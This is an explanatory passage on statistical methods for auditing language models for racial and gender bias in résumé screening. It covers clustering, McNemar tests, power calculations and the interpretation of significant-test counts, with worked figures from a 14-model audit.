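In the running example, the t-test needs a gap of about 4.9 points for significance, while the naive test needs only 1.4. The t-test assumes that the names are independent of one another and that each has a similar number of calls. With few names, it loses power but doesn't usually produce many false positives. A permutation test also has limited power with few names, because it compares the observed gap with the gap under every possible way of dividing the names into two groups. There are only 20 ways to assign six names to two groups of three,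 so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. An audit of that size therefore can't reach significance at 0.05 with this test, however large the bias or the number of calls.

The largest example of this approach is *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (2026). Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu swapped the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies into about 12,000 sentence templates, and ran them through 16 models in three languages with four kinds of prompt, producing about 1.9 billion data points. At that scale, nearly any difference would be significant in a test on individual scores, so they averaged the scores for each politician, country or company and tested the averages, explicitly to avoid pseudoreplication.

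One study reduced each politician's 796,800 scores to a single number, so its comparison of female and male politicians rested on just under a thousand observations instead of 784 million. The study also reported the size of each difference.

Averaging by politician suits a claim about politicians. Elbouanani and colleagues also used it to compare types of model, and reported that larger models were significantly more biased than smaller ones. The relevant sample for that claim is the models, and there were only 16. Testing a thousand politicians can show that two particular models differ, but not that size is the reason.

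### Adjusting the standard error

An auditor can also keep every call in the analysis and correct the standard error. The cluster-robust formula that Miller recommends is

SE² = (naive SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where n is the number of calls, s̄ is the average decision, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different calls in the same cluster. If calls that share a name tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For a gap, the auditor measures each decision from its own group's average and then combines the two groups' errors. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, puts Miller's methods into ready-made software.

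*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents break European law, using 600 requests reworded from 60 originals. The researchers ran each request ten times, averaged the ten scores, and then clustered the 600 averages by original request.

The formula assumes many independent clusters. With few clusters it underestimates the error, because the group average fits the names in the sample too closely. If each name has the same number of calls and the names' rates follow a bell curve, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 8% with ten names per group, 12% with five and 18% with three. Most statistical packages offer a correction for small numbers of clusters, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends using it. With equal calls per name, the fully corrected test is the same as the t-test on the names' averages.

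### Resampling whole clusters

A cluster bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the gap by simulation. The auditor draws names at random from each group's list, with replacement, until the new list is as long as the original. Some names appear more than once and others not at all, and the auditor includes all of a name's calls each time it is drawn. The auditor then recalculates the gap, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A range that excludes zero corresponds to a significant result.

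The choice of what to resample determines which sources of variation the interval accounts for. Gao and colleagues resampled job postings but not names, so their intervals account for variation across postings but treat the list of names as fixed.

The cluster bootstrap also needs many clusters. With three names in a group, one resample in nine contains the same name three times, and the intervals are too narrow on average. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for small AI evaluations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several methods on simulated data with known true values. With up to 100 clustered questions, bootstrap intervals and Miller's clustered intervals both missed the true value too often.

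### Modelling names and résumés as random effects

The mixed model that Judd and colleagues proposed can handle names and résumés together. In the notation of the programming language R, a suitable model for an audit is

`decision ~ group + (1 | name) + (1 + group | resume)`

The first term is the average gap between groups. The second lets each name have its own yes-rate, and the third lets résumés differ both in strength and in the size of the gap. The model has no separate gap for each name because each name belongs to only one group. People commonly leave out the résumé-specific gap by mistake, which makes repeated calls on the same résumé look like new evidence about the gap. Keller and colleagues favour models like this for AI benchmarks because they often give more precise estimates, though they require more assumptions. A later section uses these models to pool an audit's many small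 tests.

One of those assumptions is that the names' effects follow a bell curve around the group's average. A small set of names provides little information about how much those effects vary. The software may even estimate the variation as zero, in which case the model treats the names as interchangeable and again overstates significance.

A Bayesian version averages over the plausible values of the variation instead of fixing it at a single estimate. It was the only method that kept the right coverage in the clustered simulations of Bowyer and colleagues. However, they generated the data from the same model that the method assumed, which favoured it, and they tested it on a single accuracy score rather than a gap. An auditor with five names per group could reasonably use it, but the result would depend far more on the assumed distribution than on the names.

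### Looking at the names one by one

All four remedies treat the names as a fair sample of some population, but auditors rarely draw names at random. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were both distinctive and widely recognised, so their results extend at most to other names of that kind. Simonsohn argues in *Stimulus Plots* (2025) that psychologists have worried too much about generalising to other stimuli and too little about whether the stimuli they chose work for the reason they suppose. In Simonsohn's view, five to ten carefully chosen stimuli are often enough, and researchers should publish the result for each one.

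Simonsohn discusses an experiment that tested whether people prefer partners who adopt an expansive pose. Participants chose Black partners about equally often in either pose (23% and 22% of the time), and the original researchers concluded that pose made no difference. But participants chose one of those partners 47% of the time in one pose and 13% in the other, and pose had a significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half of the individual photographs.

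Five names are too few to support a broad claim about how a system treats a group, however carefully they are chosen. Simonsohn's advice to plot each name separately applies to an audit of any size, and it works well when each name has many calls. With 1,000 calls per name, chance moves a name's yes-rate by only about 1.6 points, so the plot would clearly show a 5-point spread between names, or a gap that came mostly from two or three of them.

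## Choosing the test and the number of pairs

Once an auditor has decided what counts as an independent pair, the choice of test depends on whether the system returns a yes-or-no decision or a score for each name. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two names get different decisions and on the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect.

### Tests for yes-or-no decisions

Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White name gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black name does. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such data in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs:

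z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The result is significant at the 0.05 threshold if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Many papers report the square of z instead, which is a chi-square statistic. For the 9 to 3 split in the first section, z is 6/√12 = 1.73 and the p-value is 0.083.

That is well below the 0.146 from counting coin tosses, because McNemar's formula approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. The coin-toss version is the exact McNemar test. It is also called the sign test because it uses only the direction of each discordant pair. Two other versions are common. The continuity-corrected test subtracts 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before dividing, which brings the result close to the exact one. The mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Exactly three heads in 12 tosses has a probability of 220/4,096 = 0.054, so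 the mid-p value is 0.146 − 0.054 = 0.092.

| Split of discordant pairs | Exact | Continuity-corrected | Mid-p | McNemar's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–3 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| 10–3 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| 9–2 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| 10–2 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.021 |

A 9 to 2 split is significant under two of these versions but not the other two, so the auditor should specify the version before seeing any data.

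Fagerland and colleagues calculated each version's false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true gap. At a nominal 5% level, the rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 1.9% for the continuity-corrected test, 3.5% for the mid-p test and 4.3% for McNemar's formula. The mid-p test never went above 5%. McNemar's formula did in 29% of the scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. The exact and continuity-corrected tests also need more pairs. Averaged over a range of scenarios, the exact test needed 113 pairs to find a 15-point gap with 80% power, while the mid-p test needed 104. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test or McNemar's formula, and advise against the other two in any situation.

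The mid-p test is a sensible default for a typical audit, but the exact test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% for any given number of discordant pairs, while the mid-p test does so only on average across the numbers that might occur. For example, if there are five discordant pairs and all favour the same group, the mid-p value is 0.031, but chance alone would make all five favour the same group 6.25% of the time. An audit made up of many tests of that size could therefore produce more false positives than its threshold suggests. With hundreds of discordant pairs, the four versions of the test nearly always agree.

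Some auditors still use the versions that Fagerland and colleagues reject. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which tests software for ranking job applicants, uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected test above that. An audit that follows this rule will miss some gaps that the mid-p test would find.

Every version of the test can miss a system that favours different groups in different contexts. If a model favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, b and c may be equal. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, simulated patient cases in which the direction of the effect alternated between cases, and the exact test hardly ever detected it. Counting discordant pairs without regard to direction doesn't solve the problem, because the same count can come from a consistent preference or from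 none. An auditor who expects opposite preferences should name the occupations in advance, test each one separately, and allow enough pairs for each.

### The smallest p-value a test can give

A test with very few discordant pairs can't be significant, however lopsided they are. The smallest possible exact p-value with k discordant pairs is 2 × (1/2)^k, which occurs when all of them favour the same group.

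| Discordant pairs, all one way | Smallest exact p | Smallest mid-p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

With the exact test, five discordant pairs can never reach 0.05 and six can. With the mid-p test, the minimum is five.

This limit affects even tests that look reasonably large. Suppose an auditor runs 100 pairs for one occupation, and 5.8% of all pairs are discordant, the figure for GPT-3.5-turbo in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The auditor can expect about six discordant pairs, but there is a 47% chance of five or fewer, in which case the exact test cannot give a significant result even if every discordant pair favours the same group. A published proportion of significant tests would still include such tests in its denominator.

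A stricter significance threshold raises the minimum number of discordant pairs. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) used the exact test on 30 legal cases to compare how often a swap in the input changed the verdicts of six language models. A case was discordant if the swap changed one model's verdict but not the other's. Six models make 15 possible comparisons, and a common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by that number, giving 0.0033. A comparison then needs at least ten discordant cases to pass, and ten are enough only if they all go in the same direction.

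### Tests for scores

McNemar's test needs a single yes or no for each name. If the system gives scores, or the auditor has averaged several answers to the same prompt, the auditor can subtract one name's result from the other's and test whether the average difference is zero.

Suppose a model scores eight résumés out of 100 under each name:

| Résumé | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
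| White name | 73 | 56 | 82 | 62 | 83 | 65 | 79 | 52 | 69 |
| Black name | 70 | 55 | 78 | 62 | 81 | 66 | 74 | 50 | 67 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The differences have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error is 2/√8 = 0.71. That gives t = 2.83 and a p-value of 0.025.

The t-test assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve. This is safe with hundreds of pairs but doubtful with eight, especially when the scores take only a few values, such as ratings from 1 to 5. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. If the names have no effect, each résumé's two scores were equally likely to have been swapped, so the auditor can reverse the sign of any difference and get an equally likely result. One résumé has no difference, and the signs of the other seven can be arranged in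 2^7 = 128 ways. In six of these, the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total of 16, so the p-value is 6/128 = 0.047. For yes-or-no decisions, where every difference is 1, 0 or −1, this procedure is the exact McNemar test.

With more than about 20 differences, there are too many arrangements to list easily, so researchers draw some at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used 10,000 draws and added 1 to both the number of extreme results and the number of draws. Without that adjustment, the p-value would be zero whenever no draw was at least as extreme as the observed difference, and a finite number of draws isn't enough evidence for a p-value of zero.

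The permutation test can also account for clusters. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents configure software, had tasks from 14 families of similar problems and reversed the signs of all the differences in a family together. This gave 2^14 = 16,384 arrangements. In one comparison of two models, only 24 of them were at least as extreme as the observed result, for a p-value of 0.0015. An auditor who always pairs Emily with Lakisha can likewise reverse all of that pair's differences together. With five name pairs, the smallest possible p-value is then 2/32, or 0.063.

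*Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit of AI-written résumé summaries and their effect on hiring decisions, follows the same principle. Each résumé appeared under eight names, which makes 28 possible comparisons. The researchers used those comparisons only to calculate figures such as the range of scores for each group of eight, then ran their permutation tests with one observation per group.

### What is lost by ignoring the pairs

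An ordinary two-sample t-test treats the two columns of scores above as separate samples. The scores range from about 50 to over 80 across résumés, and the test counts that variation as noise. The standard error rises from 0.71 to 5.73 and the p-value from 0.025 to 0.73, so the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level.

Ignoring the pairing can lose just as much power with yes-or-no decisions. Gemma-4-31B, one of the models in the audit by Gao and colleagues, said yes to 53% of applicants and favoured Black names by 0.67 percentage points. Only 547 of its 24,024 pairs were discordant, and 354 of those favoured the Black name. McNemar's formula gives z = (193 − 354)/√547 = −6.9, which is very strong evidence of a difference. Comparing the two yes-rates as if they came from different résumés gives z = −1.5 (p = 0.14).

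For a small gap, ignoring the pairs multiplies the variance by roughly

2p(1 − p) / ψ

where p is the overall yes-rate and ψ (psi) is the share of pairs that are discordant. For Gemma-4-31B this is 0.498/0.0228, or about 22, so an unpaired audit would need 22 times as many résumés for the same precision. GPT-oss-120b said yes to only 13% of applicants and had many more discordant pairs, so its ratio is about 2. The other 12 models fall in between.

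A paired test has more power when the two results in a pair are more strongly correlated. In an example from the manual for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics package Stata, a test with 100 pairs and success rates of 53% and 43% has 35% power when the correlation is 0.2 and 87% when it is 0.8. Miller recommends paired analysis for the same reason when two models answer the same questions.

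### How many pairs

The number of pairs needed for 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 is

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²)]² / d²

where d is the gap to be detected, and both d and ψ are proportions, so 2 points is 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from the power, because a bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. For 90% power, the auditor would use 1.28 instead. Stata credits the formula to Connor (1987).

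With 5.8% of pairs discordant, a 2-point gap requires

n = (1.96 × 0.2408 + 0.84 × 0.2400)² / 0.02² = (0.472 + 0.202)² / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Detecting a gap of 0.4 points requires about 28,400 pairs. This gap is a fifth the size of a 2-point gap, so the audit needs about 25 times as many pairs.

| Discordant share (ψ) | 5-point gap | 2-point gap | 1-point gap | 0.4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | impossible | 390 | 1,570 | 9,800 |
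| 5.8% | 180 | 1,140 | 4,550 | 28,400 |
| 15% | 470 | 2,940 | 11,800 | 73,500 |

The top left cell is impossible because a gap can't be larger than the share of discordant pairs. If only 2% of pairs are discordant, the gap is at most 2 points, even if every discordant pair favours the same group.

When the gap is small compared with √ψ, the formula is close to n = 7.84ψ/d². Turned around, it gives the minimum detectable gap, the smallest gap that a test of a given size would find with 80% power:

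minimum detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(ψ/n)

For the 200 pairs in the first section's example, with 5.8% discordant, the smallest detectable gap is 4.8 points. About nine in ten of the discordant pairs would have to favour the same group to produce it. For scores, the auditor replaces ψ with the variance of the differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2, detecting an average difference of half a point takes 7.84 × 4 / 0.25, or about 126 pairs.

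These figures apply to McNemar's formula and, very nearly, to the mid-p test. The exact test needs more pairs (about 10% more in the 15-point example from Fagerland and colleagues). The formula also assumes independent pairs, so an auditor whose pairs share names or résumés has to multiply the number of pairs by the design effect.

The value of d should be the smallest gap that would matter to whoever uses the result. Field experiments with human employers provide a benchmark. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 percentage points. In a larger experiment, cited by Gao and colleagues, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Detecting a 1.6-point gap takes about 1,780 pairs if 5.8% of them are discordant.

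### Running a pilot to find the discordant share

The auditor chooses d, the gap to detect, but has to measure ψ, the share of discordant pairs, on the system being audited. The system's yes-rate isn't enough to work out ψ, since a model with a 50% yes-rate might have almost no discordant pairs or a great many. It also isn't safe to use a figure from another model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, all 14 models judged the same applications, and the discordant share ranged from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. To detect a 1-point gap, an auditor would need about 1,780 pairs for Gemma and 11,900 for Llama.

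Even a small error in a guess can change a test's power. A plan filed on the AEA RCT Registry (2022), where economists describe experiments in advance, covered an e-mail audit of 457 Czech unemployment specialists, who would receive enquiries from senders with Czech and Roma names. The researchers wanted to detect a 5-point gap. They guessed that 5% of the specialists would reply only to the Roma sender, which gave 85% power. If the true figure were 6%, power would fall to 80%. An earlier study gave them a response rate, but not the share of people who would answer only one sender.

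For a given gap in success rates, power falls as the share of discordant pairs (those in which only one applicant succeeds) rises, and researchers rarely know that share in advance. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) identifies this as the main difficulty in audits of human employers. Vuolo and colleagues restated their advice in a chapter of *Audit Studies*, a handbook edited by Gaddis (2018). They recommend that, before collecting data, researchers estimate the proportions of pairs in which both applicants succeed, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Several sets of estimates give upper and lower bounds on the sample size. The estimates can come from past studies, but Vuolo and colleagues prefer a small pilot.

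*The Edge of Stigma* (Uggen and colleagues, 2014) had too few pairs to reliably detect a gap of the size it found. Matched pairs of young men applied for 300 entry-level jobs, and one man in each pair reported an arrest for disorderly conduct that hadn't led to a conviction. Thirty-nine employers called back only the man without the arrest, and 27 called back only the man with it. This 4-point gap was not significant at the 5% level (z = 12/√66 = 1.48, p = 0.14). With 22% of pairs discordant, a sample of 300 employers had about 31% power to detect a 4-point gap, and reaching 80% power would have taken about 1,080.

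Half the pairs in that audit were White and half were Black. Vuolo and colleagues advise treating such halves as separate experiments when calculating sample size, so a researcher who wanted a reliable answer for each race would need the full number of employers twice. Likewise, an AI audit that reports a separate test for each model and occupation needs the full number of pairs for each test. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, 2025) provides sample-size calculations for audits that vary several traits at once.

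The handbook chapter also warns that pairing isn't always the better design. Sending each employer only one applicant makes the experiment harder to detect, and it takes a smaller sample if more than half of employers would treat the two applicants differently. Neither advantage matters much for language models. They can judge the two copies in separate sessions, and in the audit by Gao and colleagues they gave both names the same answer at least 85% of the time.

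A pilot for an AI audit costs little to run, but it needs a few hundred pairs to be useful. If 17 of 300 pilot pairs are discordant, the estimate of ψ is 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6% to 8.9%. The number of pairs needed for a 2-point gap could then be between about 700 and 1,740, and a careful auditor would plan for the higher figure. The pilot has to use the same prompt, temperature and kind of documents as the main audit, since all of these can change ψ. It shouldn't be used to set d, because with 17 discordant pairs the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, which makes the pilot's gap a poor estimate of the true one.

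### Fourteen models with 24,024 pairs each

Gao and colleagues published b and c for every model, so readers can check their results with the formulas above. They sampled entry-level US job postings to match the large companies in the Kline, Rose and Walters experiment. The two profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and they drew the names at random from lists used in the earlier field experiments. All 14 models received the same prompt.

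For GPT-3.5-turbo, McNemar's formula gives

z = (953 − 443) / √1,396 = 13.7

Gao and colleagues used the continuity-corrected version, which lowers z by less than 0.03 with this many discordant pairs. In the table below, a positive gap means an advantage for White names.

| Model | Only White name gets yes | Only Black name gets yes | Discordant share | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
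| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | 3.7% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | 9.5% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | 8.1% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | 6.9% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
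| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | 3.8% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | 4.1% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | 9.2% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | 5.6% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |

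DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B have the same gap, because in both cases 249 more pairs favoured the Black name than the White one. But DeepSeek had many more discordant pairs, so its z is −5.3, compared with −6.8 for Qwen. The minimum detectable gap also depends on the discordant share. With 24,024 pairs, it was about 0.27 points for Gemma-4-31B and 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap that resampled the 6,006 job postings 2,000 times. Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places for GPT-3.5-turbo and nearly the same intervals for the other models. The four pairs for each posting therefore behaved almost like independent observations of the gap, although they shared an employer and a job title.

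The bootstrap leaves out variation between names, which matters most for the smallest gaps. Suppose each group had 40 names whose true yes-rates varied with a standard deviation of 1 point. That would add 2 × 1²/40 = 0.05 squared points to the variance of the gap. The z for Gemini-2.5-flash would shrink from −2.0 to −1.3, and for Grok-4.1-fast from −2.3 to −1.4, so neither would be significant. GPT-3.5-turbo would still have a z of nearly 8. The Gemini and Grok results are also the ones that lose significance after a correction for running 14 tests, which a later section covers.

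Having b and c also helps because the paper defines one star inconsistently. The definition is p < 0.05 in the text but significance at the 10% level in the note to the results table. Gemini-2.5-flash has one star, so a reader of the table alone would conclude that its result was not significant at the 5% level. Its counts of 926 and 1,016 give a continuity-corrected p-value of 0.043.

The estimates for all 13 newer models favour Black names, nine of them significantly. The gender audit of 13 models shows a similar reversal. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the other 12 models significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which aims to make models behave acceptably, has overcorrected an earlier bias.

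The evidence that newer models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo is strong, at least for these names and this prompt. The explanation is more speculative, because the audit didn't compare models before and after that training. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from before 2024, but it was also unusually lenient. Its yes rate was 91%, and no other model's was above 78%. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Meta released Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B within about four months of each other, and their gaps are 3.01 and 0.16 points.

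## How the share of significant tests depends on the number of pairs

In the race audit by Gao and colleagues, each model judged 24,024 pairs, and 10 of the 14 models (71%) had a significant gap at the 0.05 threshold. If the true gaps equal those in the table above, an audit with 1,000 pairs per model would give three or four significant results on average (about 25%), and one with 240,000 pairs per model would give about 13 (95%). The models, names and prompt are the same in all three audits.

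### The expected share

Suppose a real gap exists in a fraction π (pi) of an audit's tests. Each of those tests comes out significant with a probability equal to its power. Each of the others comes out significant with a probability equal to the significance threshold. On average, then,

expected share = π × power + (1 − π) × threshold

If 40% of the tests have a real gap, power is 80%, and the threshold is 0.05, the expected share of significant tests is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35, or 35%.

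Only π describes how common the bias is. Power depends on the size of the gap, the share of discordant pairs and the number of pairs, which the auditor chooses. Wilson and Caliskan's headline figure of 85.1% is a share of significant tests, so it also depends on how much data went into each test.

The table describes a system that favours White names by 2 points in every occupation, with 5.8% of pairs discordant. Every test has a real gap to detect, so π is 1 and the expected share of significant tests equals the power. The last two columns are for an audit of 27 independent tests.

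| Pairs per test | Expected discordant pairs | Expected share | Expected count out of 27 | Likely range of the count (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.5 | 26% | 7.0 | 3–12 |
| 500 | 29 | 46% | 12.4 | 7–17 |
| 1,140 | 66 | 80% | 21.6 | 17–25 |
| 2,000 | 116 | 96% | 25.9 | 24–27 |
| 5,000 | 290 | 100% | 27.0 | 27 |

The system is the same in every row, but someone who read only the first audit might conclude that the bias affects a quarter of occupations, while someone who read only the last might conclude that it affects all of them.

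The auditor can also change the share without collecting more data. With 27,000 pairs from this system, a single test would almost certainly be significant. Splitting the same pairs into 27 tests of 1,000 gives an expected share of 75%, and splitting them into 108 tests of 250 gives 26%. The system therefore looks fairer by this measure when the auditor divides the results more finely by occupation, model or job level.

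Working backwards from a published share is harder, because the share depends on both how many occupations have a gap and how large the gap is. Suppose an audit reports that 46% of its tests were significant, and that any real gap is 2 points. With 500 pairs per test, that share implies a gap in every occupation. With 1,140 pairs it implies a gap in 55% of them, and with 5,000 pairs in 43%. If the size of the gap is also unknown, the range is even wider.

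Real gaps differ in size from test to test, but the formula needs only a small change. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (Faridani, 2024) shows that in a large collection of results, the share beyond the 1.96 cut-off approaches the average power of the tests, whatever the mix of true effects, provided that researchers report every test. The mix does affect how much the share would rise if every sample were larger. It would rise quickly if many effects were of medium size, but little if most were either very large or zero. Faridani estimates that doubling every sample would raise the share by 7.2 percentage points for randomized trials in leading economics journals, and by 17.3 points for other studies in the same journals.

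Faridani has to estimate from published results how the share of significant tests would change with larger samples, but an auditor of an AI system can run the larger audit. Two systems might both have a share of 46% with 500 pairs per test, one because it has a 2-point gap in every occupation and the other because it has a huge gap in 43% of occupations and no gap in the rest. With 1,000 pairs per test, the first system's share would rise to about 75% and the second's would stay at 46%.

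The extra pairs have to be new ones. Faridani calculates that, for a collection of tests with no true effects, multiplying each existing z by √2, as if the sample had doubled, would raise the share of significant tests from 5% to 16.6%. Counting temperature-zero repeats as new pairs inflates the share in the same way when the system is even-handed.

### When power is very low

With 100 pairs per test, the power to detect the 2-point gap is about 13%. The expected share of significant tests is 5% if no occupation has a gap and 13% if all of them do, so the share gives almost no information about π.

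Political scientists have had the same problem with studies that compare cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) re-analysed 64 results from 36 such studies and found that, overall, they had little power to detect anything but large effects. A test with so little power is only slightly more likely to be significant when an effect exists than when none does. The share of hypotheses with no real effect is therefore nearly as high among the significant results as among all the hypotheses researchers tested.

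The fraction of significant tests that reflect a real gap is π × power divided by the expected share. *Bad Smells in Software Analytics Papers* (2018), a guide to common faults in software research, gives an equivalent formula in terms of odds. If a fifth of occupations have a 2-point gap, 80% of significant results reflect a real gap with 1,140 pairs per test, but only 57% do with 250 pairs.

### How much the count varies by chance

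The number of significant tests varies by chance even when the number of pairs is fixed. If the 27 tests in the table are independent and each has a 46% chance of reaching significance at 500 pairs, then usually between 7 and 17 of them will be significant, and the published share will be between 26% and 63%.

This makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. Suppose a developer releases a new version, and the count of significant tests falls from 15 to 9. The developer could announce that biased results had fallen from 56% to 33%. But the counts from two audits of an unchanged system would differ by at least six about 13% of the time.

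A confidence interval for the share of significant tests accounts for chance variation in the count, but it estimates what the share would be over many more tests with the same number of pairs, not how common the bias is. For 12 significant tests out of 27, a standard 95% interval runs from 28% to 63%. The share it estimates in this example is 46%, although every test has a real gap. With 2,700 tests of 500 pairs, the interval would narrow to about 44% to 48%, and a reader who took it as a range for how common the bias was would be more confident in a badly wrong answer.

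The interval also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 27 tests come from three models and nine occupations, and the models are so closely related that they always give the same result for a given occupation. The audit then has only nine independent results, each counted three times. The expected count is still 12.4, but the likely range widens from 7–17 to 3–21. The three models that Wilson and Caliskan tested share a base model, so their audit probably falls between this extreme and full independence. Reusing the same names in every test has a similar effect.

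Song and Tseng (2014) saw this pattern in *Hypothesis setting and order statistic for robust genomic meta-analysis*, where they simulated thousands of genetic tests at a time. Correlation between genes left the average rate of false discoveries close to its target but made the rate vary more between simulations.

### Comparing a significant test with a non-significant one

A list of significant and non-significant tests invites readers to compare them. Suppose an audit runs 500 pairs for each of two occupations and finds 29 discordant pairs in both:

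| Occupation | Favour White name | Favour Black name | Gap (points) | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 21 | 8 | 2.6 | 2.41 | 0.016 |
| Designers | 17 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

The audit gives no good evidence that the gap differs between accountants and designers. The auditor would need such evidence to claim that the system is biased when it judges accountants but not when it judges designers. The difference between the two gaps is 1.6 points, and its standard error, which combines those of the two gaps, is √(1.08² + 1.08²) = 1.52 points. This gives a z of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.29.

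Gelman and Stern (2006) made this point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. The error can occur even when p-values are far apart, not just when they fall narrowly on either side of an arbitrary threshold, like 0.049 and 0.051. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would dismiss. The corresponding z values are 2.8 and 1.3. If they come from independent experiments of equal precision, the difference is 1.5 with a standard error of 1.4, which noise could easily explain.

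An audit with 12 significant tests and 15 non-significant ones allows 180 comparisons between a significant result and a non-significant one, and this mistake is possible in each. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research, requires its reviewers to compare subgroups with a formal statistical test and does not allow them to infer a difference from the subgroups' levels of significance. An auditor who wants to say that bias is confined to certain occupations should meet the same standard.

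### Exaggerated gaps among the significant tests

The significant tests overstate the gap, which matters because auditors often follow the count with examples and would naturally pick them from these tests. With 250 pairs, 14 of them discordant, the most even split that is significant by McNemar's formula is 11 to 3, an observed gap of 3.2 points. If the true gap is 2 points, a test of this size has to overestimate it by more than half to be significant.

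Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure the average overestimate with the exaggeration ratio, which is the expected size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect size. They also calculate how often a significant estimate points in the wrong direction. At 80% power the exaggeration ratio is 1.12, small enough to ignore for most purposes. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and errors of direction become a problem below about 10%.

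In the running example, the true gap is 2 points in every test, and the average observed gaps are:

| Pairs per test | Power | Average gap, significant tests | Average gap, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 26% | 3.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 46% | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,140 | 80% | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 2,000 | 96% | 2.0 points | 0.8 points |

If the true gap is 2 points in every occupation, an auditor with 250 pairs per test would probably report a gap of almost 4 points in about a quarter of them. These results would understate how common the bias is and overstate its size. Averaging the gaps from all the tests, significant or not, gives 2 points.

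At low power, only extreme estimates pass the significance threshold. Wickelmaier (2021), in *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests*, therefore describes the apparently large effect behind a significant result from a small test as a statistical artefact. People may find such a result especially impressive because a large effect seems the best explanation for finding anything with so little data.

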